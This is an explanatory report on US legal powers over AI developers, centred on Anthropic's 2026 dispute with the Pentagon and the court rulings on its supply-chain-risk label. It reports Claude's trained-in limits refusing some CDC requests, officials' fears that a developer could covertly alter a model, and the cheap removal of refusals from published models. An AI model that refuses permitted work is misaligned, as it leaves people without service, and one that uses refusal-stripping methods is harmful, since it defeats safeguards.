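A company has 10 or 15 working days to accept or reject most rated orders, depending on the priority, and must give its reasons for a rejection in writing. Willfully disobeying a valid order is a crime, punishable by a fine of up to $10,000, up to a year in prison, or both. A large developer could easily pay the fine, but prison is a serious threat to its executives. The government can also ask a court to order compliance. A company that disobeys the court risks contempt and the kind of doubling fines that Twitter and Yahoo faced.

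Charlie Bullock, a lawyer who has studied how the DPA applies to AI, expects that a developer would comply under protest and immediately ask a judge to suspend the order, a process that can take only days. Complying avoids prosecution, but if the judge refuses, the military can use the model while the case goes on, and a later victory would not undo a surveillance programme or an attack.

The government may not need to issue an order. Baker observes that a power the government might have is sometimes enough to get a company to agree. Rozenshtein argues that Hegseth only needed a threat credible enough to change Anthropic's behaviour. The uncertainty about Title I helps the government, because a company's lawyers cannot promise the board that the company would win in court.

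### A law that may expire on 11 December

Most of the DPA is temporary, and Congress has renewed it at least 53 times, according to Taxpayers for Common Sense. It lapsed in October and November 2025 and was next due to expire on 30 September 2026. A stopgap spending bill extended it to 11 December (Congressional Record, 2026), and GovConWire's *New CR Blocks New Defense Production Starts* (2026) reported that Trump signed the bill on 2 September.

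On 30 November Congress had still not passed a replacement for the stopgap, according to *December deadline to avoid US government shutdown looms* (Trapnell, 2026). Senator Mike Rounds expected another stopgap lasting into February or March. That would keep the DPA in force only if it contained a similar sentence extending the act.

If the Defense Production Act lapses, the government will lose some of its powers over an AI developer and keep others. The account of rated contracts here comes from *Defense Production Act Lapse Effects on Rated Contracts and Orders*, which the law firm Haynes Boone wrote about the 2025 lapse.

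| Power | During a lapse |
|---|---|
| New rated contracts | Stop |
| Adding a priority rating to an existing contract | Stops |
| New orders under a contract that already has a rating | Arguably continue |
| New compelled contracts and allocation | Stop |
| Demands for information under Title VII | Stop |
| Voluntary agreements with antitrust protection | Continue, because Congress made this power permanent |

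A lapse in the act would therefore protect a developer with no rated contract better than a developer that already supplies the military under one. Either way, the protection would probably be short, because the act has strong support in both parties.

A longer-lasting change may come from the DPA Modernization Act, H.R. 7688, which would extend the DPA to 30 September 2031. Congressional Research Service's *The DPA Modernization Act of 2026* (2026) explains that the bill would let the president use Title I only to address a national emergency he has declared, a declared natural disaster or a public health emergency. Currently, he can use it if he considers an order necessary or appropriate for national defense. The House Committee on Financial Services approved the bill 41–0 in April 2026, but by mid-August nobody had introduced a matching bill in the Senate.

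The new condition would be weaker than it sounds, because the president declares national emergencies himself and dozens are already in force. In the tariff case, the Supreme Court ruled on what the emergency law allowed and did not question the emergencies. The government would still have to connect its order to a particular emergency, and a judge could check that connection. For example, an emergency about Iran would be a poor reason to make a developer drop its terms everywhere.

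Presidents have also stretched the meaning of national defense under Title III of the Defense Production Act (DPA). In 2026 the Trump administration committed up to $425 million of DPA money to upgrading 13 coal-fired power plants and another $42 million to a gas pipeline to New York, according to Roll Call's *Defense Production Act funds steered to GOP-backed energy projects* (2026). Biden had used the same title for clean energy. Grabow (2026) argues in *The Defense Production Act*, published by the libertarian Cato Institute, that the act has become an all-purpose tool for presidents of both parties. If national defense is read broadly enough to include a gas pipeline, an AI developer is unlikely to persuade a court that its model falls outside the term.

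### Government shares in AI companies

The government can also seek influence by becoming a part-owner of a company. In July 2025 the Pentagon agreed to buy $400 million of stock in MP Materials, which mines rare earths. In August Trump demanded that the chief executive of the chipmaker Intel resign. Two weeks later the government took a stake of about 10 percent in Intel for $8.9 billion, most of it from grants that Congress had already approved under the CHIPS Act. In June 2026 there were public statements about the government taking shares in AI companies too.

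The legal basis for such stakes is doubtful. The CHIPS Act was written to subsidize factories, and critics questioned whether it let the government ask for shares in return. Title III of the DPA is about expanding production, and H.R. 7688 would limit its use for equity investments, which suggests legislators see a gap in the present law. The nearest court ruling concerns the insurer AIG, in which the Federal Reserve took a stake of almost 80 percent in 2008 in return for an emergency loan. In 2015 a judge held that the law had not allowed this, but awarded the shareholders nothing because their shares would have been worthless without the loan. An appeals court later ruled that they had no right to sue.

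The AIG case shows how hard it is to challenge a government stake once the company has agreed to it. The directors who accept the deal are unlikely to sue, and other shareholders may have no right to, so a developer that objects has to refuse before it signs.

Intel had large unpaid federal grants that the government could turn into shares. Leading AI developers don't, so the government would have to buy a stake or trade something for it. Ten percent of a developer worth $500 billion would cost $50 billion, more than the roughly $30.4 billion the Defense Department requested for all DPA work in fiscal 2027.

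The government could trade approvals that an AI developer needs for money or control, at almost no cost to itself. In August 2025 Nvidia and AMD agreed to pay it 15 percent of their revenue from certain chip sales to China in return for export licences, although the Constitution forbids taxes on exports. In June 2025 the government let a Japanese company buy US Steel in return for a "golden share", a single share with veto rights over decisions such as moving the headquarters. That deal went through the committee that reviews foreign investments for security risks. AI developers have raised money from Gulf state funds, so the same committee could have some power over them.

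A government stake in a company does not always bring control. In the Intel deal, the government took no board seat and agreed to vote with the board on most matters. A golden share in an AI developer would give the government far more control if it covered model releases or the terms on which the company supplied its models.

### Taking the whole company

Under the Constitution, the government may take private property for public use if it pays "just compensation", a power called eminent domain. Compensation is normally the market price, meaning what a willing buyer would pay a willing seller. The power covers more than land. The Supreme Court has applied the compensation rule to raisins, to a coal mine that the government ran during the Second World War, and, in *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto* (1984), to trade secrets. It would very likely also apply to model weights that a developer keeps confidential.

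A president can't use eminent domain without Congress, which has to authorize the taking and provide the money. The price of a leading AI developer could be hundreds of billions of dollars, and the two sides could spend years in court over it. They would have to value a business whose worth depends on staff who might leave as soon as the government took over.

One old seizure law is still in force, in the military draft act of 1948. It lets the president order goods that Congress has authorized for the armed forces and, if the company refuses to fill the order, take over the "plant, mine, or other facility". The government would owe compensation. Truman's lawyers admitted in *Youngstown* that he had not met the law's conditions. The law also fits AI poorly, because it covers "articles or materials", and a model that answers questions over the internet looks more like a service. But an appeals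 court stretched the word "production" to cover Montgomery Ward, so the word "articles" may not protect a developer.

Taking only a copy of the weights would be cheaper and faster, and would let the company keep operating, but the government would still need legal authority. A federal law lets the government use any patented invention without permission, and the owner can then sue for payment. But that law doesn't cover trade secrets or require anyone to hand over a file. The rule on items not supplied would be an obstacle to a DPA order for the weights, at least if the developer has never sold them.

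### Why analysts expect soft nationalization

Because a takeover needs support from Congress, money and cooperative staff, many analysts expect the government to gain control in smaller steps. In 2024 Deric Cheng and Corin Katzke of the research group Convergence Analysis argued that soft nationalization was more likely than full public ownership. The government could use contracts, security rules, export licences and the DPA to get much of the control it wanted, while private investors kept paying for the research.

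A developer could accept government controls one at a time, finding each acceptable. It might agree to government security vetting for its staff to win defense contracts, then to officials on site because the vetted staff handle secrets, then to restrictions on who can buy the model. None of these steps looks like a seizure, so there may never be a good moment to sue. The steel companies had one because Truman seized their mills with a single order.

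Others think the government would act more suddenly in a crisis. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, predicted in 2024 that the government would be running its own advanced AI project by 2027 or 2028, probably with the leading companies as its contractors. Even he did not predict that the government would buy those companies. Congress can also move quickly when most members agree, as it did with the CLOUD Act.

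The deals with Intel, US Steel and Nvidia fit the prediction of gradual control fairly well, but "soft nationalization" is loosely defined. If it includes every contract and safety rule, the prediction could hardly fail, and most large defense companies were softly nationalized long ago. It is more useful to ask whether a company can still refuse a particular demand, and what happens to it if it does.

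China has gone further without buying its AI companies outright. Developers there must register their algorithms and pass a security assessment before offering a chatbot to the public. In 2021 a state-backed investor bought 1 percent of one of ByteDance's main Chinese subsidiaries and gained the right to name one of the subsidiary's three directors. The Communist Party also has committees inside large private companies. These are all forms of soft nationalization, and the US government has versions of some of them. But an American developer can ask an independent judge to suspend an order within days, and it can publicly criticize the officials who issued it. Either would be much riskier for a Chinese developer.

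## Anthropic's refusal of the Pentagon's terms in 2026

In 2026 Anthropic publicly refused to let the US military use its Claude models for every lawful purpose. The Pentagon designated the company a supply chain risk, a label it had never before given to an American company. In August one court struck down the designation, ruling that it punished Anthropic for its public criticism. In September another court upheld a parallel designation, finding that the Pentagon had reacted to Anthropic's refusal of a contract term.

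### Two limits in a contract

US defense and intelligence agencies began using Claude in 2024, and from March 2025 the military had its own version, Claude Gov. Relations were good. Anthropic received a Top Secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting and, in July 2025, a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026).

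Anthropic's terms for the military were looser than those for ordinary customers. They allowed offensive cyber operations and the analysis of foreign intelligence but forbade mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, in which weapons choose and attack targets without a human decision. Only the contract imposed these two limits. Anthropic could not see the military's prompts and had no technical way to enforce its terms.

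In 2025, limits trained into the commercial version of Claude led it to refuse some prompts from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention. Anthropic worked with the agency to fix this, but government lawyers later brought up the incident repeatedly in court.

In the fall of 2025, Anthropic and the Pentagon discussed putting Claude on GenAI.mil, a Pentagon AI platform. The Pentagon wanted Anthropic to replace all its restrictions with a clause allowing "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of them but kept two, on lethal weapons and surveillance. Dario Amodei, its chief executive, argued that Claude was not reliable enough to control lethal weapons, where a mistake could be grave. He also argued that the law on surveillance had not kept up with AI. For example, officials can buy records of people's movements without a warrant, and a model could combine them into a detailed profile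 of each person.

NTD's *Federal Appeals Court Allows Pentagon to Designate Anthropic as a Supply-Chain Risk* reported that the Pentagon has said it does not intend to use Claude for either purpose. The Pentagon objected to a supplier having any say. Emil Michael, the under secretary who led the negotiations, said Anthropic's leaders had told him in December that the military would have to call the company in real time to get an exception. If that is accurate, his worry was reasonable, because a commander in battle can't wait for a supplier's approval.

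Michael also complained because an Anthropic executive had questioned a contractor about Claude's part in a sensitive operation abroad. Media reports identified the contractor as Palantir, a data-analysis company, and the operation as the US capture of Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, on 3 January 2026. Michael wrote that the episode "raised material doubts" about whether Anthropic would make its software stop working, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026). Anthropic suggested that it was a misunderstanding. Amodei had told the Pentagon that the company did not object to Claude's use in the operation, and the government did not dispute this in court.

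On 9 January, Defense Secretary Hegseth directed the Pentagon to put "any lawful use" language into every contract through which it bought AI. Amodei and Michael continued to trade drafts politely by email, but both sides were blunter in public. Amodei published a long essay calling for "bright red lines" against the abuse of AI by democratic governments, and news reports quoted Hegseth rejecting models "that won't allow you to fight wars".

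### The deadline of 27 February

Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February. According to Sarah Heck, Anthropic's head of policy, whose account the government did not dispute, Hegseth praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called the company's concerns understandable. He also said that many other vendors had never raised them. He then gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on Friday, 27 February, to accept "all lawful uses". If it refused, he would designate it a supply chain risk, or he might use the Defense Production Act to compel it to supply Claude without restrictions.

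The threats are hard to reconcile, since one implies that Claude is too dangerous to use and the other that it is too important to do without. The Pentagon could answer that a product it depends on but does not control is both dangerous and essential, but that would be a reason to have a second supplier, and Hegseth said he already had several.

Amodei refused on 26 February. In a public statement he accepted that the Pentagon "makes military decisions", but said that Anthropic could not "in good conscience" remove the last two restrictions. He had repeatedly offered to help the military move to another supplier.

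President Trump posted an order at 3:47 p.m. on 27 February, before the deadline, telling every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology. Departments such as the Pentagon had six months to phase it out, and he threatened "major civil and criminal consequences" if the company did not help with the transition. A little over an hour later, Hegseth announced the supply chain designation and said that no company doing business with the military could conduct "any commercial activity" with Anthropic. Taken literally, that would have covered Amazon and Google, which sell to the military and also supply Anthropic with computing power.

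Officials produced the justification afterwards. Michael's four-page memorandum is dated 2 March, and Hegseth signed the formal determination the next day. Anthropic received its notice on 4 March. That morning Michael sent Amodei revised contract language and wrote, "I think we are very close here," but they did not reach a deal. Within days the Pentagon's chief information officer ordered Anthropic's products removed from all Pentagon systems, with a deadline of 180 days.

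Civilian agencies had already acted on Trump's post. The Treasury ended its use of Claude, the State Department told staff to cancel everything with Anthropic, and the Department of Veterans Affairs suspended access.

### Two laws and two courts

Hegseth relied on two laws at once, and challenges under them go to different courts. The older, 10 U.S.C. 3252, dates from 2010, when Congress worried that foreign suppliers could sabotage military computer systems. The other is the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 (FASCSA). *Anthropic Challenges the Pentagon's Supply Chain Risk Determination* (Hickey, 2026) explains that FASCSA lets a company that receives an exclusion notice petition the federal appeals court in Washington, D.C., within 60 days. Anthropic filed both challenges on 9 March.

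| | 10 U.S.C. 3252 | FASCSA |
|---|---|---|
| Who poses the risk | "An adversary" | "Any person" |
| What they might do | Sabotage, maliciously introduce unwanted function, or otherwise "subvert" a system | Sabotage, maliciously introduce unwanted function, extract data, or otherwise "manipulate" a product |
| Court | Federal trial court in San Francisco | Federal appeals court in Washington, D.C. |
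| Request for early relief | Granted on 26 March | Denied on 8 April |
| Decision | Designation set aside on 27 August | Designation upheld 2–1 on 25 September |
| Appeal | By the government | By Anthropic |

Neither law mentions a supplier that openly refuses a contract term. In the San Francisco case, the government had to show that Anthropic was an "adversary", which was difficult because the Pentagon had cleared the company to handle classified information. In the Washington case, it only had to show that someone might "manipulate" Claude.

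### Why the San Francisco court ruled for Anthropic

On 26 March, Judge Rita Lin in San Francisco blocked Trump's order, Hegseth's announcement and the designation while the case continued. The government appealed but did not ask for an emergency stay. Lin's final ruling in August gave Anthropic almost everything it had asked for. The main exception was a claim that Trump had exceeded his constitutional powers.

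Much of the ruling concerns how Claude works. In his memorandum, Michael warned that Anthropic could disable the model or change its behavior "in the middle of ongoing warfighting operations". Anthropic showed that it could not, and the government offered no evidence to the contrary. Once a Claude model is running on military systems, it does not change, and the company can't access it or shut it down. Updating it requires replacing it with a newly trained model, which the Pentagon and its cloud providers test first.

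The government then argued instead that Anthropic might secretly build its own moral judgments into a future version of Claude, and that the Pentagon no longer trusted the company not to. It conceded that Claude was otherwise no riskier than any other "black box" model. Only the Pentagon's distrust therefore set Anthropic apart, and Michael had based that distrust largely on the company's "increasingly hostile manner through the press".

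To prove retaliation under the First Amendment, a company must show that it engaged in protected speech, that the government's response would discourage an ordinary person from speaking, and that the speech was a substantial reason for the response. The government can still win by proving that it would have done the same without the speech. It made this argument against Anthropic, saying that it acted only when the company refused the contract term.

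Lin rejected this for three reasons. The two restrictions had been in the contract for two years, during which the government praised Claude and raised no security concern. Nobody had mentioned a supply chain risk until the dispute reached the newspapers. And if officials feared secret changes to the model regardless of what the contract allowed, signing it would not have removed their fear.

The last of these points is clever but less persuasive than the others, because Hegseth had told Anthropic on 24 February that it could avoid the designation by accepting his term. The extent of the punishment is a better argument for Lin's conclusion. Anthropic's refusal of a contract term explains why the Pentagon would stop buying Claude, but not why Hegseth told defense contractors to stop all business with Anthropic, including work unrelated to the military.

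Lin also held that Hegseth had no power to order that boycott, that Anthropic did not meet the definition of a supply chain risk, and that the government should have let the company respond before punishing it. She set the designation aside and barred the government from enforcing the orders. But she accepted that the Pentagon was free to choose another AI supplier.

The Pentagon's defenders think the judge gave its practical problem too little weight. Joel Thayer of the America First Policy Institute filed the only outside brief on the government's side in Washington. In *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, Thayer (2026) accepted that a company may criticize the government and decline its business. He objected to the uncertainty created when the supplier of a critical system keeps control over lawful military uses of it.

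### Why the Washington court ruled for the Pentagon

On 8 April, in their first ruling, the three judges in Washington (Karen LeCraft Henderson, Gregory Katsas and Neomi Rao) refused to suspend the FASCSA designation while they considered the case, but agreed to hear it quickly. They weighed "a relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against having judges manage how the military got AI during an active conflict, according to Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. The United States was fighting Iran at the time.

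Katsas wrote the majority opinion in the D.C. Circuit's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026), and Rao joined it. Anthropic had argued that Congress was thinking of hostile states and other bad actors, but the majority relied on the ordinary meaning of the statute's words. It read "manipulate" as "to skillfully arrange, operate, or control" and "deny" as to decline to grant or allow, according to *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) by CCIA, a trade association for computer and communications companies.

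On that reading, a company poses a covered risk if it designs its product to decline some tasks. *US appeals court upholds Pentagon's supply chain risk label on Anthropic* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the majority noted that restrictions built into Claude had more than once stopped it from doing what government users asked. The judges did not doubt Anthropic's noble intentions, but they held that the definition "turns on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it".

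Anthropic repeated that it had no back door or remote "kill switch". The majority answered that the military needs new versions of Claude, that Anthropic shapes each one through training, and that the Pentagon can't rely on AI systems "trapped in amber". So the risk arises every time the company retrains the model. This argument is more serious than Michael's original one because it is based on something Anthropic really does. Testing a new model before use, which Lin thought important, can catch many problems but can't prove that the model has no unwanted behavior. But every AI developer trains its own models, so the argument also applies to whichever company replaces Anthropic.

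The majority agreed that the First Amendment protects Anthropic's advocacy on AI safety. But it found that the Pentagon had excluded the company for refusing an essential contract term, not for supporting more regulation of AI.

FASCSA normally requires the government to give a company notice and a chance to reply before excluding it. Hegseth skipped this, citing urgency. Anthropic (2026) told the court that it did not receive the determination until 19 March, 16 days after he signed it. The majority held that any error was harmless, because Anthropic later made its case to the Pentagon and Hegseth rejected it on 3 June. That reasoning makes the duty to give notice easy to ignore, because an official who has already announced a final decision, as Hegseth did on 27 February, is unlikely to change his mind three months later.

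Henderson's dissent was about the word "manipulate", which comes at the end of a list in the statute that includes "sabotage" and "maliciously introduce unwanted function". Judges often read a general word at the end of a list as covering the same kind of thing as the words before it, so Henderson took "manipulate" to mean deliberately subversive and deceptive acts. Anthropic had been open about its restrictions from the start, and she did not think Congress meant the law to cover a contractor's "honest and upfront enforcement" of terms the government disliked.

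She also described what the ruling would mean for the next supplier: "Agree to the Secretary's demands or risk being designated a national security threat". The majority's reading does seem to have that effect, because if motive is irrelevant and training a model counts as manipulation, only accepting the Pentagon's terms separates a safe developer from a dangerous one. In *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc*, Frazier (2026) criticized the majority for relying on a dictionary when Congress's own words described different threats.

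### Where the rulings conflict

The two courts' readings of the statutes don't conflict. The majority in Washington wrote that it had "no quarrel" with Lin's reading of the older law, which has a narrower definition.

Lin and the judges in Washington disagree about why the Pentagon acted, which may be partly because they were reviewing different actions. Lin was also reviewing Trump's order and Hegseth's boycott, which contain the insults and the broadest penalties. The judges in Washington were reviewing only the FASCSA exclusion, which is closer to an ordinary decision not to buy something. Hegseth's deadline supports the Washington majority's view because it tied the threat to a contract term, while Michael's memorandum supports Lin's because it lists Anthropic's public statements among the reasons for distrusting the company. Officials may well have had both motives. If so, the result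 depends on how strictly a judge requires the government to prove that it would have done the same to a company that had said less in public.

The courts also disagreed about urgency. Lin found that the government had not shown any, and pointed out that it kept seeking a contract with Anthropic after the designation. The majority in Washington accepted that the Pentagon needed to move quickly and could hear from the company afterwards.

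The Washington ruling has more practical force. It leaves the FASCSA designation in place, which according to MeriTalk bars defense contractors from using Claude on their military contracts. The designation does not bind civilian agencies. *Developments in Anthropic Challenges to Department of War Supply Chain Risk “Designation”*, an account of the early litigation on the law firm Wiley's site, noted that the government had not issued a government-wide exclusion order under the act.

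### Rival developers

The Pentagon had other AI suppliers. Elon Musk's company xAI had already accepted the "all lawful use" standard for classified work before Hegseth's deadline, and OpenAI announced its own deal with the Pentagon within hours of the break with Anthropic. OpenAI's contract also allowed all lawful purposes, but the company said the contract ruled out mass domestic surveillance and the use of its models to direct autonomous weapons, and that it would keep its own safety controls on the system. A few days later, after criticism, OpenAI added more explicit wording on surveillance.

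Amodei doubted that these protections would do much. In a leaked internal memo, he called OpenAI's safety layer "safety theater" and accused the company and the Pentagon of telling "straight up lies". His judgment deserves some caution because OpenAI had just taken his customer. But his doubt has a basis, because if a contract allows every lawful use, a promise to rule out surveillance adds little unless it covers surveillance that is currently legal.

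The OpenAI deal also somewhat undermines the Pentagon's position. If OpenAI's description of its contract is accurate, the Pentagon accepted limits from OpenAI much like those it punished Anthropic for insisting on. The Pentagon could reply that OpenAI had agreed to the Pentagon's wording and let it decide what was lawful.

On the day Anthropic sued, employees of its rivals OpenAI and Google filed, in their personal capacities, a brief supporting it. Thirty-eight people who work on AI told the San Francisco court that the government's actions would chill professional debate about the technology's risks.

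### Customers and supporters

Before Lin's injunction, more than 100 business customers had contacted Anthropic, worried about being associated with it. One partner with a multi-million-dollar contract moved its work for the Food and Drug Administration to a competing model. Anthropic told the court that, if the measures stood in full, it could lose 50 to 100 percent of its revenue from defense contractors and similar clients, and several billion dollars of revenue in 2026.

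These were the company's own forecasts, made to persuade a judge to intervene, and Lin's rulings later removed the broadest measures. Anthropic has not publicly shown its actual losses. The label still discourages customers beyond the contracts it covers. After the September ruling, lawyers at Blank Rome advised government contractors to consider whether to stop using Anthropic's products entirely, according to Law360's *What Anthropic Security Ruling Means For Gov't Contractors*. Stopping may be simpler for a contractor than proving that none of its military work involved Claude.

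The government never fully stopped dealing with Anthropic. In April, the company announced Mythos, a model with strong cybersecurity abilities, and briefed senior officials on it. Amodei met White House officials on 17 April to discuss working together. News reports said that NASA and the National Security Agency, which is part of the Defense Department, had begun using Mythos. Lin cited these contacts as evidence that officials did not really see Anthropic as a saboteur, and the government submitted nothing to explain them.

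In the Washington case 15 outside briefs supported Anthropic. Their authors included:

- 149 former judges
- retired senior officers, former service secretaries and the former defense secretary Leon Panetta
- the American Civil Liberties Union
- industry associations, including CCIA
- Catholic theologians
- Alan Rozenshtein, the scholar of corporate resistance to surveillance

Apple attracted similar support in 2016. The range of Anthropic's supporters makes it harder to dismiss the case as the complaint of one company with unusual politics. Their support did not change the result, though, and the trade associations had their own interests, since their members also sell to the government and would like to keep their current terms.

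### The appeals

On 13 October Anthropic asked the full appeals court in Washington to rehear the case. It argued that the majority had given the defense secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, and that an American company now gets less chance to defend itself than a group the government wants to designate a foreign terrorist organization, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026). The Pentagon declined to comment.

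Full appeals courts rarely agree to rehear a case that a panel has decided. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, nevertheless predicted on 20 November that the full court would probably do so here, because it had reversed rulings that favored the executive in three major cases since 2018. If it agrees, it will normally cancel the panel's ruling while it considers the case, but the designation itself could stay in force.

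The government's appeal of Lin's March injunction was still open in October, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. U.S. Department of War*. The Ninth Circuit had paused the appeal to wait for the outcome of the case in Washington. By late November, the two sides had not settled either case.

### What Anthropic kept and what it lost

| Test | Result by late November 2026 |
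|---|---|
| Did the company withhold it? | Yes. It never agreed to the two uses |
| Did the result last? | So far. The government has not used the Defense Production Act or sought a new law |
| What did it cost? | The Pentagon's contracts, an unknown amount of other business, and legal fees |
| Effect on other companies | Worse under FASCSA, somewhat better under the older law |

Anthropic kept its terms, and although Trump and Hegseth punished the company for refusing, their orders did not make it supply Claude for surveillance or autonomous weapons. Apple resisted an order to write new software in 2016, whereas Anthropic was only threatened with such compulsion before the government chose to stop buying from it instead. The government could do so because it had other suppliers, which makes this case more like Qwest's than Apple's. Anthropic's refusal did not stop the military from using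 other companies' models for surveillance or autonomous weapons, within whatever limits their contracts set.

Anthropic lost its largest military customer and, for now, the more important of the two court rulings. Lin's decision does not bind other judges. Every challenge under FASCSA goes to the appeals court in Washington, so that court's reading of "manipulate" applies to every company that sells technology to the government, unless the full court, the Supreme Court or Congress changes it. Anthropic may still get that reading changed, but neither case could make the Pentagon buy Claude.

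## Which of these strategies an AI developer could use

Anthropic could keep its terms because the Pentagon was able to buy from its rivals. A developer would have a harder time if the government wanted one particular model and had legal power to demand it. The five strategies come from phone makers, email providers and search engines, whose circumstances an AI developer only partly shares.

### Design: weights compared with keys

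Signal can deliver encrypted messages without reading them, so its engineers could leave the keys on users' phones. An AI developer cannot give up access to its model weights in the same way, because its computers need them in usable form every time the model answers a question. The developer therefore always has the weights to hand over. Like Signal, it can keep few records of its customers' conversations, but that does not help when the government wants the model.

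A company can also recover more easily from surrendering an encryption key than from having its model copied. Levison could have replaced Lavabit's keys for about $100. A developer cannot recall a copy of its weights, so it can only train a better model and wait for the old one to become outdated.

Developers build limits into the model itself by training it to refuse certain requests. That training adjusts the same numbers that store the model's knowledge, and further training can adjust them again. Removing the refusals costs far less than the original training because the model already has the abilities. In 2023 researchers removed most of the refusals from one of Meta's large published models for under $200. Most later work has had similar results. In 2025, before publishing an open model, OpenAI trained the refusals out of a version of it to learn how dangerous a hostile user could make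 the model.

The main exception is to leave knowledge out of a model instead of training it to refuse. In 2025 researchers at EleutherAI, a non-profit, and Britain's AI Security Institute removed texts on dangerous biology from a model's training data. The model then resisted lengthy attempts to teach it the subject. This is the closest a developer can come to Signal's practice of keeping almost no user data, but it works only for narrow subjects. Mass surveillance needs abilities that ordinary customers also pay for, such as reading messages, matching names and writing summaries.

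Publishing the weights would not help a developer that objects to particular uses, because the government could download them like anyone else. Meta's licence for its Llama models banned military use, but Reuters reported in 2024 that researchers linked to the Chinese army had used one of the models to build a tool. Days later, Meta gave US defense agencies permission to use Llama. Publishing the weights does prevent a government from taking sole control of a model, but it also makes the model available to every other government.

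A developer could also split control of the weights, so that several people or organisations must agree before anyone can use them. This defends well against a thief or a rogue employee. But a government with power over all of these people or organisations can order each of them to agree, although each might go to court first. If one of them is in another country, the developer depends on that country's government, as ByteDance depended on Beijing.

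Hardware safeguards have a similar weakness. Some AI chips can keep a model encrypted except while they are using it, and can prove to a distant computer which software they are running. In principle, a chip could be designed to run a model only with an approved set of limits. But somebody has to hold the key that approves the software, and the government can direct its order at them, much as the FBI sought an order against Apple because Apple held the signing key.

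Anthropic's arrangements for the military gave it less control than any of these designs would. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California described a monitoring tool in Claude Gov that gives each prompt a risk score. Anthropic cannot see the scores, and the tool cannot block anything. This lack of control helped Anthropic in that case, where the Pentagon had accused it of keeping a way to interfere.

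Trained-in limits can also hurt a developer legally. The D.C. Circuit counted them as support for the Pentagon's finding that Claude was a security risk. Its first example was Claude's refusal to help make biological, chemical, nuclear or radiological weapons, a limit that few officials would want to remove. The court's reasoning does not distinguish that limit from one on surveillance, so a developer that relies on trained-in limits has to expect the government to cite them against it.

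### Shutdown: who else has a claim on the company

Levison owned Lavabit and could close it in a day. The directors of a frontier developer answer to investors who have put in billions of dollars and might sue them for closing the company. Dissolving a company also normally requires a shareholder vote under the law of Delaware, where most large American companies incorporate. Some investors do care about more than returns. The Omidyar Network and the Nathan Cummings Foundation, for example, joined a brief supporting Anthropic, according to the D.C. Circuit's docket. But signing a brief is a much smaller sacrifice than losing an entire investment.

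Developers have also signed contracts for computing power worth billions or tens of billions of dollars, according to *Can You Nationalize a Frontier AI Lab?*, an essay by jhallard, an engineer who worked on the technical side of such a lab. A company that closed would still owe that money. If it went bankrupt, its model weights would be among its most valuable assets, and a court-appointed trustee would normally have to sell them to pay creditors. A defense contractor could be among the bidders.

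Closing the company would not remove its model from use, either. Developers sell their models through cloud companies such as Amazon and Google, whose computers run copies. If Anthropic had closed in March 2026, the copies of Claude on military systems would have kept running. The Pentagon would not have received later versions, but it already had a replacement in OpenAI.

A developer in a dispute cannot lawfully erase the weights to prevent this. A company that expects a lawsuit or an investigation has to preserve the evidence, and a model that the government has demanded would very likely count as evidence. Erasing the weights would also destroy property that cost hundreds of millions of dollars to produce and in which shareholders and lenders have a stake, whereas the keys that Silent Circle and CryptoSeal erased were worth nothing to anyone else.

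A developer can temporarily withdraw a product. On 12 June 2026 Anthropic disabled two of its newest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, for all users after the Commerce Department ordered it to keep them from foreign nationals, as Fortune (2026) reported. The department ended the order on 30 June, according to Digital Policy Alert (2026). Anthropic was obeying the order, and went further than it required, so the case is weak evidence about whether a shutdown can change a government's mind. It suggests that a developer can survive more than two weeks without its best products.

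### Exit: staff, data centers and export controls

Telegram could leave Russia because it needed little more than some programmers and rented servers. A frontier developer needs enormous data centers with their own power supply, and building new ones abroad would take years. It would also need advanced chips, and the United States controls their export.

Moving the weights abroad is itself an export, and the June order suggests the government could stop one quickly. The government published neither the order nor its legal basis. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* (2026) gives the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 as the most likely basis. That act lets the Commerce Department tell a company by private letter that it needs a licence for an activity that may involve weapons of mass destruction. The department often sends these letters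 to chip companies about particular customers in China, but the order to Anthropic covered every foreign national anywhere, including those in the United States and Anthropic's own non-citizen employees.

A developer that began moving its weights to London or Toronto could receive a letter like that within days. Many of its researchers could leave without the weights and take valuable knowledge with them, but American law can also apply to citizens abroad. Since 2022 it has restricted the help that Americans, wherever they live, may give to advanced chipmaking in China.

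The Chinese founders of Butterfly Effect, the Beijing start-up behind the AI agent Manus, have already tried to move an AI business out of China. Manus became famous in March 2025, and that May the company raised $75 million in a round led by the American investor Benchmark. In July it closed its Chinese offices, laid off dozens of people and moved to Singapore without asking Chinese regulators, according to *China orders Meta to unwind US$2 billion buy of AI startup Manus*, a Reuters report in The Standard. The move got it around American limits on investment in Chinese AI and Chinese limits on sending technology abroad. In December, Meta bought the company for more than $2 billion.

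China's commerce ministry began an investigation within days. The authorities noted that Manus still relied on Chinese talent and technology (Fortune, 2026). In March regulators summoned founders Xiao Hong and Ji Yichao to Beijing for talks, then barred them from leaving the country. On 27 April the government ordered the parties to undo the sale. By then, Manus's earlier investors had been paid and its staff had moved into Meta's Singapore offices.

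The sale was reversed. Tencent and other investors bought the shares back from Meta, according to a person close to the deal quoted in Lianhe Zaobao's *Manus经历收购风波后融资5亿美元 创始人肖弘已解除边控* (2026). On 8 October Butterfly Effect announced that it had raised more than $500 million at a valuation of $4 billion. China has lifted the founders' travel bans, and the company keeps an overseas headquarters in Singapore, but Chinese investors are now its leading shareholders. All 17 jobs it advertised on 8 October were in Beijing.

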